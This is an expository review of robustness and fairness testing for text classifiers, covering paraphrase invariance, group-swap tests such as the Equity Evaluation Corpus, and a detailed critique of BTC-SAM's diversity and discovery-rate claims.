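Researchers often use an LLM as the reviewer to save money, with mixed results. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o rejected five of 2,400 paraphrases, and its ratings were close to those of people. *SECA* (2025), a study of rewordings that cause LLMs to make false statements, compared its automatic equivalence check with two human annotators. The check approved everything the annotators approved, but one annotator rejected 23% of the rewordings it approved and the other rejected 32%. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that an LLM's verdict can also depend on how the tester words the instructions.

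Using one model to write, filter and judge the tests is riskier, because it can repeat the same mistake at each step. This could have happened when GPT-4o approved its own paraphrases of financial news. Such mistakes cause false alarms when another classifier is under test. If the same LLM is also the classifier under test, they can hide failures instead, because the LLM will probably give both versions the same label and pass the test even if the sentiment has changed.

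Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to write many of the variants and also tested it alongside two other models. They acknowledge that this could have introduced bias. Hermes 2 still had the highest failure rate of the three, 21%, but without variants from another model it is impossible to tell whether bias lowered that rate.

It is better to have several judges check a paraphrase than one. Faghih and colleagues ran a stricter version of their test on factual questions and mathematics, in which a paraphrase counted only if GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 both accepted it, and their main findings held. However, two models from one company may well make the same mistakes. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) added human judgements of 500 paraphrased questions to check that its results did not depend on biases common to its LLM judges.

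### From 180 reported failures to 108

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 variants through an invariance test and gets 180 reported failures, the same rate as Cho and colleagues' average. If 40% of these are false alarms, the number of real failures is

$$180 \times (1 - 0.40) = 108$$

The 40% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. With the 0% to 70% range that Cho and colleagues found, the number of real failures could be from 54 to 180. Dividing 108 by 1,000 also understates the failure rate slightly, because at least 72 of the variants were not valid tests. Excluding those gives 108 out of 928, or 11.6%.

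The false alarm share is calculated only from reported failures, so it doesn't measure how often the test missed an error among the other 820 variants, which passed. Some may have passed because the classifier gave the same wrong label to both the original and the variant, or because it kept its old label when a bad variant had reversed the sentiment.

The tester has to label some of the passes to estimate how many failures the test missed. Suppose people label a random 200 of the 820 passes and find that the classifier was wrong on 10 of them. That 5% rate implies about 41 errors among the 820, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22 to 74. The test would then have caught 108 of about 149 errors, or 72%.

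## Swapping the social group named in a sentence

A program needs only a word list to swap the group named in a sentence, for example by changing "he" to "she". Judging whether the new sentence should get the same score is harder, because the answer can depend on history, stereotypes and what writers usually leave unsaid.

### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) formally defined the group swap in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. Their classifier predicted toxicity rather than sentiment. It estimated the chance that an internet comment was rude enough to make people leave a discussion, and gave "Some people are gay" 98% and "Some people are straight" 2%.

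For a text $x$, let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of versions that swap one identity term for another from a fixed list. A classifier has counterfactual token fairness if

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

where $s$ is the score and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the tester will accept. "Token" signals that only words change. The definition doesn't cover how a text would have read if the person in it had really belonged to another group, which could affect far more than one word.

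One bad pair breaks this rule, so Garg and colleagues report the average score difference over all the swaps, which they call the gap. They computed it only for texts of up to ten tokens, because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense.

Many fairness audits compare error rates instead. A standard called equality of odds requires the classifier to be right equally often for texts that mention group $a$ and group $b$, separately for each correct label $y$:

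$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid y, a) = P(\hat{y} = y \mid y, b)$$

A classifier can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose "Muslim" appears only in a site's restaurant reviews and "Christian" only in its bookshop reviews. A classifier that gets all of these right has equal error rates, but it might still get every bookshop review wrong once a tester swaps in "Muslim". Another classifier might ignore both words and so pass every swap, but have unequal error rates for the two groups because it is much worse at bookshop reviews than at restaurant reviews. Unlike a swap test, equality of odds also requires human labels.

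### Swaps that should change the score

Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for swaps after which the output should differ. Their example is "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight", which isn't one. Sentiment tests have the same problem, as these invented examples show:

| Original | After the swap | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| You drive like a woman. | You drive like a man. | An insult that relies on a stereotype stops working |
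| Women finally won the vote in 1920. | Men finally won the vote in 1920. | A true statement about progress becomes false |
| The caterer served pork to our Muslim guests. | The caterer served pork to our Christian guests. | A serious complaint becomes an ordinary remark |

An invariance test on the caterer sentences would penalise a classifier for using a relevant fact about Islam. Garg and colleagues partly avoided such cases by focusing on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, since the label of a harmless comment rarely depends on which group it names. They warn that in sentiment analysis, the cases where the group matters may not be confined to one label. The sentence about the vote is positive and the one about the caterer is negative, so a tester has to check the pairs instead of dropping one label.

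A classifier should give "Betsy was helpful" and "Lakisha was helpful" the same score. If the scores differ, the classifier has a fault, but the tester can't be sure that race is the cause, because names also hint at a person's age and social class, and some are much rarer than others.

Swapping a single word can also leave other references to the original group in place. For example, replacing only "Christians" in "Christians go to church" can produce "Jews go to church". To avoid this, *BTC-SAM* (2025) uses an LLM to replace every reference to the group. Some words have no counterpart. For example, the word lists in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) leave "transition" unchanged when it refers to transgender people.

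Word lists also sometimes pair terms of different kinds. *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (2026) describes a test that changes "He leads the American firm to success" to "She leads the Asian firm to success". The paper classifies this as a swap of gender and race, but "American" is a nationality, and here it describes a company. A financial classifier could legitimately score news about American and Asian firms differently, though probably not for a sentence this vague.

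### Training a classifier to ignore the group

Garg and colleagues also tried three ways of closing the gap in toxicity scores. "Blindness" replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder, so the classifier can't tell which group the text mentions. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments with their original labels. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training objective whenever a comment and its swapped version get different raw scores:

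$$\sum_{x} J(x) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |g(x) - g(x')|$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary training loss, $g$ is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. These were the average gaps on non-toxic comments:

| Method | Identity terms used in training | New identity terms |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
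| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Blindness and logit pairing nearly eliminated the gap for the terms on the training list but reduced it little for other terms. A tester who uses the developer's own word list could therefore conclude that a classifier is fair when it has only learned to ignore those words.

A zero gap doesn't mean the scores are sensible either. The blind classifier gave "Some people are gay", "Some people are straight", "Some people are Jewish" and "Some people are Muslim" the same toxicity score of 0.61, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would label all four toxic. "Christian" wasn't on the training list, and "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16. Logit pairing did much better, scoring all five sentences at 0.13 or 0.14.

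Overall quality barely changed, but the classifier trained with logit pairing missed more toxic comments that mention a group. It missed 83 that the original classifier had caught and caught only 20 that the original had missed. Asymmetric counterfactuals, where a comment is toxic because of the particular group it names, explain about a third of the 83 misses (27, in one researcher's judgment).

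The average difference between groups in the share of non-toxic comments correctly recognised fell from 0.084 to 0.041, but the difference for toxic comments rose from 0.082 to 0.112. A developer who trains a classifier to pass swap tests should probably also check its error rates for each group.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) presents the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the best-known set of group swaps for sentiment. The corpus is built from 11 templates. Seven contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with [person] was [heartbreaking]", and the other four are neutral, such as "I saw [person] in the market".

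The person slot has 60 possible fillings. Forty are first names, ten for each combination of gender and race (African American or European American), and 20 are phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son". Each emotional template also takes 20 emotion words. This gives

$$7 \times 60 \times 20 + 4 \times 60 = 8{,}640$$

sentences. Teams in a 2018 competition on emotion in tweets ran their systems on these sentences without knowing what they were for.

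Fifty teams sent in 219 submissions, but only 36 of those predicted sentiment, as a score from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The other 183 predicted the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested each submission for a consistent difference between groups, with a strict threshold to allow for the large number of tests. For sentiment they found:

| Comparison | Submissions |
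|---|---|
| Higher scores for women | 22 |
| Higher scores for men | 9 |
| No significant gender difference | 5 |
| Higher scores for European American names | 29 |
| Higher scores for African American names | 4 |
| No significant racial difference | 3 |

The racial pattern was more lopsided and also appeared in the emotion scores. Most submissions predicted more anger, fear and sadness, and less joy, for sentences with African American names. The teams used many different methods, so no single method is likely to be the cause. A simple baseline trained only on the competition's training tweets also showed small differences, though its sentiment scores were more positive for African American names.

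Most of the differences were small. In the 22 submissions that favoured women, the pairs with a higher score for the woman differed by 0.023 on average, and those with a higher score for the man by 0.013. The net effect must therefore be below 0.023. The largest difference for a single pair was 0.34.

Small effects can be statistically significant when there are enough pairs. The test statistic is

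$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between paired scores, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. The gender comparison used 1,584 pairs, but only 44 of them came from the neutral templates. With the same average and spread, cutting the number of pairs to 44 divides $t$ by $\sqrt{36} = 6$. An overwhelming result of $t = 12$ would become $t = 2$, which just misses the ordinary 5% threshold.

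This probably explains an odd result in the study. On the neutral sentences alone, 31 of the 36 sentiment submissions showed no significant gender difference, compared with 5 on the full set. Yet the average differences were slightly larger on the neutral sentences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that the smaller test had less statistical power.

The full test may also overstate the evidence because it treats the 1,584 pairs as independent, though they reuse the same 11 comparisons between women and men (ten pairs of phrases and one pair of averages over names) in different sentences. If a system scores "my girlfriend" unusually high or low, that will show up in every template.

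These results are out of date because the systems predate BERT, but researchers still use the sentences. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the corpus "a bias stress test rather than a demographic mirror". The corpus can show that a system reacts to names, but not how often that reaction would affect real texts.

### Forty rewordings of seven templates

Eleven templates cover only a few of the ways to mention a person. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) asked whether the conclusions would hold if the templates were reworded. They wrote 40 modified versions of the seven emotional templates by hand. For instance, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [sad]" to "[Person] is feeling [sad] due to the situation". A small group of language-processing experts voted on which modifications to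 keep.

They then fine-tuned one RoBERTa model to label tweets positive or negative and compared the probabilities it gave the positive label for men and women. They used a paired t-test to sort the templates by whether these probabilities were higher for men, higher for women or not significantly different. Six of the seven original templates had higher probabilities for men, and the seventh showed no significant difference.

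Of the 40 modified templates, 27 stayed in the same category as their originals and 13 changed:

| Original template | Modified template | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for men | No significant difference | 9 |
| Higher for men | Higher for women | 1 |
| No significant difference | Higher for men | 3 |

An auditor who chose different wordings could therefore have reached a different verdict on a given template. But the table is weaker evidence that the bias itself changed, because in 12 of the 13 changes the result only went from significant to not significant, or the reverse.

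Suppose that men score 0.010 higher in the original template and 0.007 higher in the modified one, with a standard error of 0.004 in both. The original has $t = 2.5$ and is significant, while the modified template has $t = 1.75$ and isn't. But the two effects differ by only 0.003, which is well within chance. To find out whether rewording changed the effect, a tester should test the change directly:

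$$D = \bar{d}_{\text{modified}} - \bar{d}_{\text{original}}$$

Both templates can take the same names and emotion words, so the tester can calculate this change for each filling and test whether the average differs from zero. For sentiment, Seshadri and colleagues report how many templates fell into each category, which isn't enough to calculate $D$.

The one reversal looks more serious, but it could also be luck. Even if the model treated men and women identically, 40 tests at the 5% level would still produce about one significant result in favour of women.

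The modified templates agree quite well on direction. Men scored significantly higher in 28 of them and women in one. The effect of the modifications varied by template. All 12 modifications of "[Person] told us all about the recent [grim] events" and "The situation makes [person] feel [sad]" stayed in their original category, while three of the six modifications of the "conversation" template lost significance. The templates support the claim that this model slightly favours men in sentences of this kind, but no single template supports a precise estimate of how much.

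Some of the modifications change the meaning as well as the wording. One turns sentences like "My daughter feels happy" into "My daughter is dealing with a great situation", which uses a different list of emotion words, and "dealing with" implies that the situation is a problem. Another replaces finding oneself in a situation with "managing" it. These changes matter less than they would in an ordinary paraphrase test, because the man's sentence and the woman's sentence change in the same way and should still get the same score as each other. But they make it harder to attribute a changed result to phrasing alone.

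Another reason not to generalise from one model is that the direction of bias can differ between models. Seshadri and colleagues trained theirs on tweets from the 2018 competition, but it favoured men, whereas most of the sentiment submissions to that competition favoured women.

They found larger swings on tasks other than sentiment. In one, a language model filled a gap in a sentence, and they measured the share of positive traits that it associated more with men than with women. This share was 22% with the template "[person] is [trait]", 67% when "is" became "was", and 6% with "can be described as". Because the size of the measure changed, not just its statistical significance, these results are better evidence that a single template can mislead. In another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the gender difference in the share of neutral predictions went from −0.114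 to 0.175 when the template changed from active to passive.

### Naming a group that writers usually leave out

English-language writers often mention that a chief executive is female or that a president is Black, but seldom mention that one is male or White. Linguists call this markedness. Writers label the "marked" group and leave readers to infer the default. A template that inserts a racial adjective for every group therefore produces common phrases for some groups and unusual ones for others, and adding more templates with the same flaw doesn't help.

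In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024, since updated), Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues tested whether this might distort sentiment results. They fine-tuned models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to label text positive, neutral or negative. They then filled three sets of templates with adjectives for six groups: American Indian, Asian, African American, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White.

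For each group $g$, they compared the rate of a given error with the average over all groups:

$$d(g) = \text{FPR}(g) - \overline{\text{FPR}}$$

The false positive rate (FPR) for negative sentiment is the share of positive and neutral sentences that the model wrongly labels negative. For positive sentiment, it is the share of neutral and negative sentences wrongly labelled positive. A group that a model treats unfavourably should have a gap above zero for negative sentiment and below zero for positive sentiment.

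Most of the models showed this unfavourable pattern for White people on templates that Amazon researchers developed. Some also showed a smaller excess of wrongly negative labels for African Americans and Asians. The pattern for White people was similar but weaker on templates adapted from a study of "regard", or social perception.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are really biased against White people. They suggest that the models make more errors on phrases with an explicit "White" because such phrases are rare in training data. They call this a hypothesis, and their experiments don't test it directly. A direct test could compare common and rare phrases for the same group.

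Some of the gap may instead come from asymmetric swaps. One Amazon template is "It was a splendid show of [race] heritage", with the expected label "positive". Many readers would take "a splendid show of White heritage" to be about white nationalism, so this swap looks asymmetric, and a classifier that scores the versions differently is arguably responding to a real difference in meaning.

The third set of templates avoids this problem. It consists of neutral job descriptions such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". Every model was less likely to wrongly call these positive when they included the word "White", which supports the idea of an artefact. But only the RoBERTa and Llama 2 models were also more likely to call them negative. For the other models, that gap was near zero. Stating the default group seems to lower scores, but the evidence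 that it makes neutral text look negative is less consistent.

Four models prompted to label the Amazon templates without fine-tuning gave similar results. In nearly all the tests, they wrongly labelled sentences naming White or African American people as negative more often than average. Fine-tuning alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the pattern, although these models were only 43% to 72% accurate. Markedness can't easily explain the result for African Americans, because writers do tend to state their race.

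Newer models in the study had smaller gaps between groups on one measure, wrongly negative labels. Averaged over the three sets of templates, the gap between the groups with the most and fewest such labels was 0.207 for Llama 2 13B and 0.020 for Llama 3 8B. But OPT 125M, an older and much smaller model, had a gap of 0.039. On wrongly positive labels, Mistral 7B had about as large a gap as Llama 2 13B. Much newer models have since replaced all of these, so a current audit would have to measure the gaps again.

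A tester can look for this artefact by adding a version that names no group, such as "A cartoonist is a person who...". If "White cartoonist" scores lower than plain "cartoonist", the word "White" has an effect that a typical text about a White cartoonist would never trigger. Kohankhaki and colleagues would prefer real texts whose group is known from other information, such as what people say about themselves. Such texts avoid unnatural phrases, but they differ in many other ways, so the tester loses the matched pair.

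### Adding a group to a text that had none

Many recent tests add a group instead of swapping one. In Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the researchers took 100 texts and put 21 different demographic descriptions in front of each, covering race, gender, sexual orientation and age. Three small language models labelled the sentiment of the originals and the 2,100 variants. The flip rates were:

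| Model | Changed labels | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 634 | 30.19% |
| Mistral 7B | 377 | 17.95% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B | 693 | 33.00% |

Oliveira and colleagues go too far in counting every changed label as a fairness violation, because each variant differs from its original in at least two ways. It names a particular group, and it has extra words at the start. The same problem arose with "She thinks the traffic is heavy", where the new subject also turned a fact into an opinion. Without a variant that adds something harmless, such as "a tall person", nobody can tell how much of the 30% is due to the group named.

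The models also received different background material for each version. Before labelling a text, the system searched a collection of online comments, some of them toxic, and added the four closest matches to the prompt. The number of toxic comments among the four changed for 28.52% of the variants. Adding a racial term could therefore change the label directly or by making the search return more toxic comments. Oliveira and colleagues call the search the main cause of the failures, but they didn't run the models without it.

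Both routes matter to users if a company deploys the whole system, but telling them apart is important for fixing the fault and for any claim about the models themselves.

Race accounted for 47% to 50% of the changed labels in each model, and Oliveira and colleagues conclude that racial cues are the most problematic. The shares alone don't support this conclusion, because the researchers don't report how many of the 21 descriptions were about race. If ten were, race would account for 48% of the changes even if every description had the same flip rate. A flip rate for each category would show whether racial descriptions change labels more often. It would be better still to compare the variants with one another, for example "Black" with "White", since both add the same kind of description.

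One study does include a neutral word as a control, though for a task other than sentiment. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or "standing" at the same place in the same texts and measured how a performance score changed across five models. The average changes were +0.0247 for "White", +0.1020 for "Black" and −0.0079 for "standing". Subtracting the change for "standing" leaves +0.0326 and +0.1098, so the shifts are not explained by inserting an adjective alone. However, the study used only one control word, and another neutral word might have moved the scores more. A tester could use several neutral words, or a paraphrase baseline like the one Yang and colleagues applied to medical questions.

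*GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) generates more varied tests by combining many attributes in each prompt, such as age, ethnicity, job and income. It compares the emotional tone of an LLM's replies before and after changing these attributes, so it measures how a model responds to people rather than how it labels the sentiment of a sentence. The tone differed when it should have matched in 73% of pairs for GPT-4 and 69% for Llama 3, compared with 54% and 51% for simple templates.

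Some of Srinivasan and Abdel's pairs shouldn't get responses in the same tone, which weakens their case that the higher rates are a sign of a better test. In one example, a male nurse "is recognized for his exceptional patient care" and a female nurse "is not recognized" for hers. GenFair would record a fairness fault if a model congratulated the man and sympathised with the woman, even though both responses would be appropriate.

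## Combining rewording with group swaps

Seshadri and colleagues found that rewording a template can change the result of a bias test, which is a good reason to try each group swap in many wordings. An LLM can write these much faster than a person can. *BTC-SAM* presents a system of the same name that generates sentences about social groups, swaps the groups and varies the wording. Its developers conclude that varied wording reveals biases that the original sentences miss. BTC-SAM produces more varied sentences than templates do, but the test failures used to support that conclusion could have other causes.

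### From a list of groups to 23,562 sentences

The tester supplies only a type of bias and a list of groups, for example "race" with "Black" and "Asian". An LLM does the rest, with a separate prompt for each step:

| Step | What the LLM does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Lists ideas that people associate with each group | Asian: "engineer" |
| Sentences | Writes a sentence that links the group and the concept | An Asian engineer wins an award for research in robotics |
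| Group swap | Replaces every reference to the group | A Black engineer wins the same award |
| Lexical variety | Changes the words, and in half the variants the sentiment | An "Eastern technician" secures an "esteemed prize" |
| Syntactic variety | Restructures the sentence and adds context | The award goes to the engineer, "showcasing his exceptional skills" |
| Topical variety | Writes about the same group on new subjects | An Asian entrepreneur launches a technology company |

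The LLM swaps the groups again after each of the last three steps, so every new sentence has a version for each group. The versions of one sentence form a test case. The main experiment used GPT-3.5, which newer models have since outperformed, and covered 27 groups across seven types of bias. It produced 928 original cases, 3,575 lexical variants, 873 syntactic variants and 522 cases on new topics. These 5,898 cases contain 23,562 sentences, about four per case.

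The lexical step changes the sentiment because GPT-3.5 tends to write flattering sentences. Between 78% and 93% of the originals were positive, so they would rarely expose a classifier that is biased only when it reads complaints. The prompt therefore asks for four variants of each original: two with synonyms, and two that reverse the sentiment with antonyms or a negated verb. If a share $b$ of the originals is positive and the LLM follows the instructions perfectly, the positive share of the lexical variants is

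$$\frac{2b + 2(1 - b)}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The full set still leans positive because the other steps don't reverse sentiment. If those steps keep the same share of positive cases as the originals, 61% to 67% of all cases are positive.

A classifier passes if it treats all the groups in a case alike, whatever label it gives them, so this is not a directional test even when the sentiment is reversed. A negation that only weakens the sentiment is therefore acceptable, as long as every version contains it. This makes the design much more forgiving than a test that requires "not" to flip the label.

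The lexical prompt also includes an instruction not to change the group, but the LLM sometimes does. In the table, it changed "Asian" to "Eastern" and the engineer to a technician.

### Filtering and human review

The group swap also works as a filter. When the developers asked for a sentence about a male leader, the LLM wrote one about a CEO with "a confident stance" without mentioning the CEO's gender. Swapping the gender left the sentence unchanged, so BTC-SAM discarded it. The filter also catches sentences based on a misunderstanding, such as one for "straight" in which someone's cousin "went straight to the court" to play basketball.

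A first, mostly automatic round of filtering removed 1,279 cases. Two of the developers then independently checked every remaining sentence and removed another 635. (The paper gives the total as 2,248, but these figures add up to 1,914.) This is more checking than many studies of generated tests report, but the reviewers were judging their own system, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed.

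The paper's list of examples on which more than one classifier failed still includes some doubtful cases. In one, a blind student makes "tactile paintings" while an autistic student makes "vibrant paintings". A classifier could reasonably score the second sentence higher, because "vibrant" is praise and "tactile" is not. In another, a pastor at a church enjoys soup during Ramadan, while in the Muslim version an imam eats biryani at a mosque.

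The developers report that the LLM invented a Muslim "Friday school" to match a Christian Sunday school, and that it tied sports and foods to religions for no good reason. They recommend that people inspect the generated sentences, and warn against using BTC-SAM as the only measure of bias.

### How to measure diversity

Lexical diversity is the variety of words in a set of sentences. The simplest measure is the number of distinct words. The type-token ratio divides this by the total number of words:

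$$\text{TTR} = \frac{\text{distinct words}}{\text{all words}}$$

BTC-SAM measures syntactic diversity, the variety of sentence structures, with tree edit distance, following *Controllable Paraphrase Generation with a Syntactic Exemplar* (2019). A program parses two sentences, removes the words from the parse trees and counts how many nodes it must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other.

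A coarser measure, pattern diversity, uses only the top two levels of each tree, which Ramírez, Berro and colleagues (2021) call a syntactic pattern in *Crowdsourcing Diverse Paraphrases for Training Task-oriented Bots*. It is the number of distinct patterns divided by the number of paraphrases.

Here is how the measures work on four short sentences:

| Sentence | New words | Edit distance from the first sentence | Pattern |
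|---|---|---|---|
| The waiter was rude. | 4 | – | noun phrase, verb phrase |
| The server was impolite. | 2 | 0 | noun phrase, verb phrase |
| The waiter was very rude. | 1 | 1 | noun phrase, verb phrase |
| Sadly, the waiter was rude. | 1 | 3 | adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase |

The set has 8 distinct words out of 18, so the type-token ratio is 0.44. It has two distinct patterns among four sentences, so pattern diversity is 0.5. "Very" adds one node to the tree, while "Sadly" adds an adverb phrase, the adverb inside it and a comma.

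Syntactic patterns miss a good deal of variation. *Crowdsourcing syntactically diverse paraphrases with diversity-aware prompts and workflows*, by Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, gives an example in which "search for a restaurant" and "look for a place to eat" share a pattern, and only "where to eat?" has a different one. The second phrase adds the most vocabulary but no new structure.

One set of paraphrases can have lower lexical diversity than another but higher syntactic diversity. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, had two LLMs paraphrase bank customers' requests while avoiding certain common words. Falcon-40B's paraphrases contained only about 640 distinct words, against 1,656 for ChatGPT, but their average edit distance from one another was higher, at 25.9 against 18.4. Falcon's word count was lower partly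 because only 1,646 of its 5,850 outputs were usable, and a smaller set tends to contain fewer distinct words.

None of these measures detects whether a sentence is a good test. Replacing "rude" with a random adjective would add as much vocabulary as replacing it with "impolite".

### Longer sentences are not necessarily more diverse

BTC-SAM's sentences average 22.08 words, longer than those in the three test sets its developers compare it with. Sentences average 7.15 words in the Equity Evaluation Corpus; 14.75 in CrowS-Pairs, for which crowdworkers wrote sentences about stereotypes; and 17.89 in BiasTestGPT, which ChatGPT wrote from lists of groups and concepts. The developers infer from the greater length that BTC-SAM's sentences are more lexically diverse.

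The inference doesn't hold, because a longer text also repeats more words, such as "the", "was" and "and", which usually lowers the type-token ratio. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) shows the effect on a similar measure, which adds up the shares of words and short phrases that are distinct. A collection of news articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64, while human summaries of them, averaging 52 words, scored 3.16. The study concludes that such scores are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ. One crude remedy is to cut all the texts to the same length.

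The number of sentences matters too. These figures follow from the counts in *BTC-SAM*:

| Test set | Distinct words | Per test case | Per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 135 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 2,971 | 1.97 | 0.99 |
| BiasTestGPT | 4,077 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| BTC-SAM | 5,693 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

BTC-SAM looks twice as diverse as BiasTestGPT per test case, but the two are equal per sentence, because BTC-SAM's cases contain about four sentences and those of the other sets about two. The versions of one sentence mostly repeat the same words, so counting per sentence lowers the score of a set that covers more groups. Both ratios also tend to fall as a set grows, which favours the small CrowS-Pairs. A fairer comparison would use equally large samples with one version from each case. BTC-SAM's advantage over the templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus is so large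 that it would surely remain in such a comparison.

The evidence for syntactic diversity has a more basic problem. One table reports "S-unique" scores, which the developers describe as a measure of distinct syntactic patterns. The syntactic variants score highest, at 28.19, compared with 20.41 for the originals, 21.19 for the lexical variants and 20.97 for the new topics. The paper calls this compelling evidence of greater syntactic diversity.

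These scores are almost certainly average sentence lengths. Weighting each one by its number of sentences gives

$$\frac{3657 \times 20.41 + 14325 \times 21.19 + 3481 \times 28.19 + 2119 \times 20.97}{23582} = 22.08$$

which is exactly the average number of words per sentence that the paper reports elsewhere. The same calculation for the neighbouring column, headed "GF-score", gives 127.5, which matches the reported "mean length of sentences", presumably in characters. So the table shows only that the syntactic variants are about eight words longer than the originals. That is no surprise, since their prompt told the LLM to add context.

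The edit distances are better evidence. On average, the syntactic variants were 4.80 edits from their originals and the lexical variants 2.50, so the syntactic step did change the structure more. But 4.80 is too low for complete parse trees. Each extra word adds at least one node, so eight extra words should produce an average distance of about eight or more. The developers may have compared only the upper levels of the trees, which can greatly reduce the distance. In *ParaFusion* (Jayawardena and Yapa, 2024), paraphrases of news sentences were 29.09 edits from their originals on complete trees, but only 4.92 on the first three levels.

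The two kinds of variety also overlap. The syntactic variants contain 3,142 distinct words, more than the 2,761 in the originals, despite having slightly fewer sentences. If a classifier fails on a syntactic variant, the cause could be the new structure, the new words or the added context.

In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) use vocabulary as a proxy for "bias coverage", or how many biases a test of an LLM covers. They correct for prompt length, but new words don't always bring in new stereotypes. For example, describing the same award in 20 different ways adds vocabulary but still tests only one situation.

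### Discovery rates against three other test sets

The developers ran the four test sets on 14 popular classifiers from Hugging Face. A classifier fails a case if any two versions get different labels, or if their scores differ by more than 0.2. The discovery rate is the average share of cases failed:

$$\text{discovery rate} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{f_k}{N}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classifiers, $N$ is the number of test cases, and $f_k$ is the number of cases that classifier $k$ fails. The middle columns below show the reported rates in percent. The last column is a rough estimate that accounts for the number of groups.

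| Type of bias | Groups in BTC-SAM | Equity Evaluation Corpus | CrowS-Pairs | BiasTestGPT | BTC-SAM | BTC-SAM, estimated per swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 4.7 | 13.4 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Age | 3 | – | 13.1 | 4 | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| Disability | 4 | – | 31.4 | – | 20.5 | 7.4 |
| Religion | 4 | – | 12.2 | – | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | – | 20.0 | – | 17.2 | 6.1 |
| Nationality | 5 | – | 11.2 | – | 14.4 | 3.8 |
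| Race | 5 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 5 | 11.2 | 2.9 |

The number of groups matters for the same reason as the number of paraphrases tried per sentence: each one gives the classifier another chance to fail. If each swap away from the first group independently causes a failure with probability $p$, a case with $n$ groups fails with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^{n-1}$$

If $p$ is 5%, the failure rate is 5% with two groups, 14% with four and 19% with five. The last column gives the value of $p$ found by solving this equation. These estimates are crude because real failures in one case are not independent, but they change how the categories compare. Race, for instance, has nearly twice the discovery rate of gender but only half the estimated rate per swap. The extra groups may also explain why BTC-SAM has higher rates than CrowS-Pairs on religion and nationality, since a CrowS-Pairs case contains just one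 pair.

Invalid pairs also raise the discovery rate, which the paper treats as an indicator of a test set's effectiveness. One CrowS-Pairs example replaces Asian people with White people in a sentence that blames their driving on the shape of their eyes, and the result makes no sense. A set full of such pairs could easily have the highest rate, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the set is effective.

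The comparison with templates is also uncertain because the paper's figures disagree. On the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the separate results for the 14 classifiers average 9.2% for gender and 12.2% for race, but the summary gives 4.7% and 7.2%. BTC-SAM's gender results average 11.2%, which is the summary's figure for race. Since the detailed table also has no race results for BTC-SAM, a row may have the wrong label. If the correct rates for race are 12.2% for the corpus and 11.2% for BTC-SAM, the old templates exposed slightly more failures than the new sentences.

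Averages also hide large differences between classifiers. On religion, the failure rate ranged from 4.3% to 47.7%. The DistilBERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 was the steadiest, and it also had the lowest rate on nationality, at 3.0%. Yet the same model gave a short, neutral sentence about a film very different scores depending on whether it named France or Afghanistan. BTC-SAM seems to have largely missed this gap despite using thousands of richer sentences. It tested different nationalities, and its sentences usually express a clear opinion, which may leave less room for the nationality to affect the score.

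### Failures that appear only after rewording

The developers argue for diversity mainly from cases where a classifier passed the original and failed a reworded version. On average, each classifier failed 117.57 of the 928 original cases, or 12.7% (the paper gives 13.34%). It also failed 50.64 lexical variants and 7.86 syntactic variants whose originals it had passed. The developers conclude that all aspects of linguistic diversity matter in bias testing.

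Added together, the new failures come to half as many as the originals produced, which sounds like a lot. But the developers needed 4,448 variants to find them. The rates are

$$\frac{50.64}{3575} \approx 1.4\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{7.86}{873} \approx 0.9\%$$

An estimated 12.7% of the variants came from originals that had already failed, so they could not produce new failures. Excluding them raises the rates only to about 1.6% and 1.0%. The lexical step found over six times as many new failures as the syntactic step, mostly because it produced four times as many variants.

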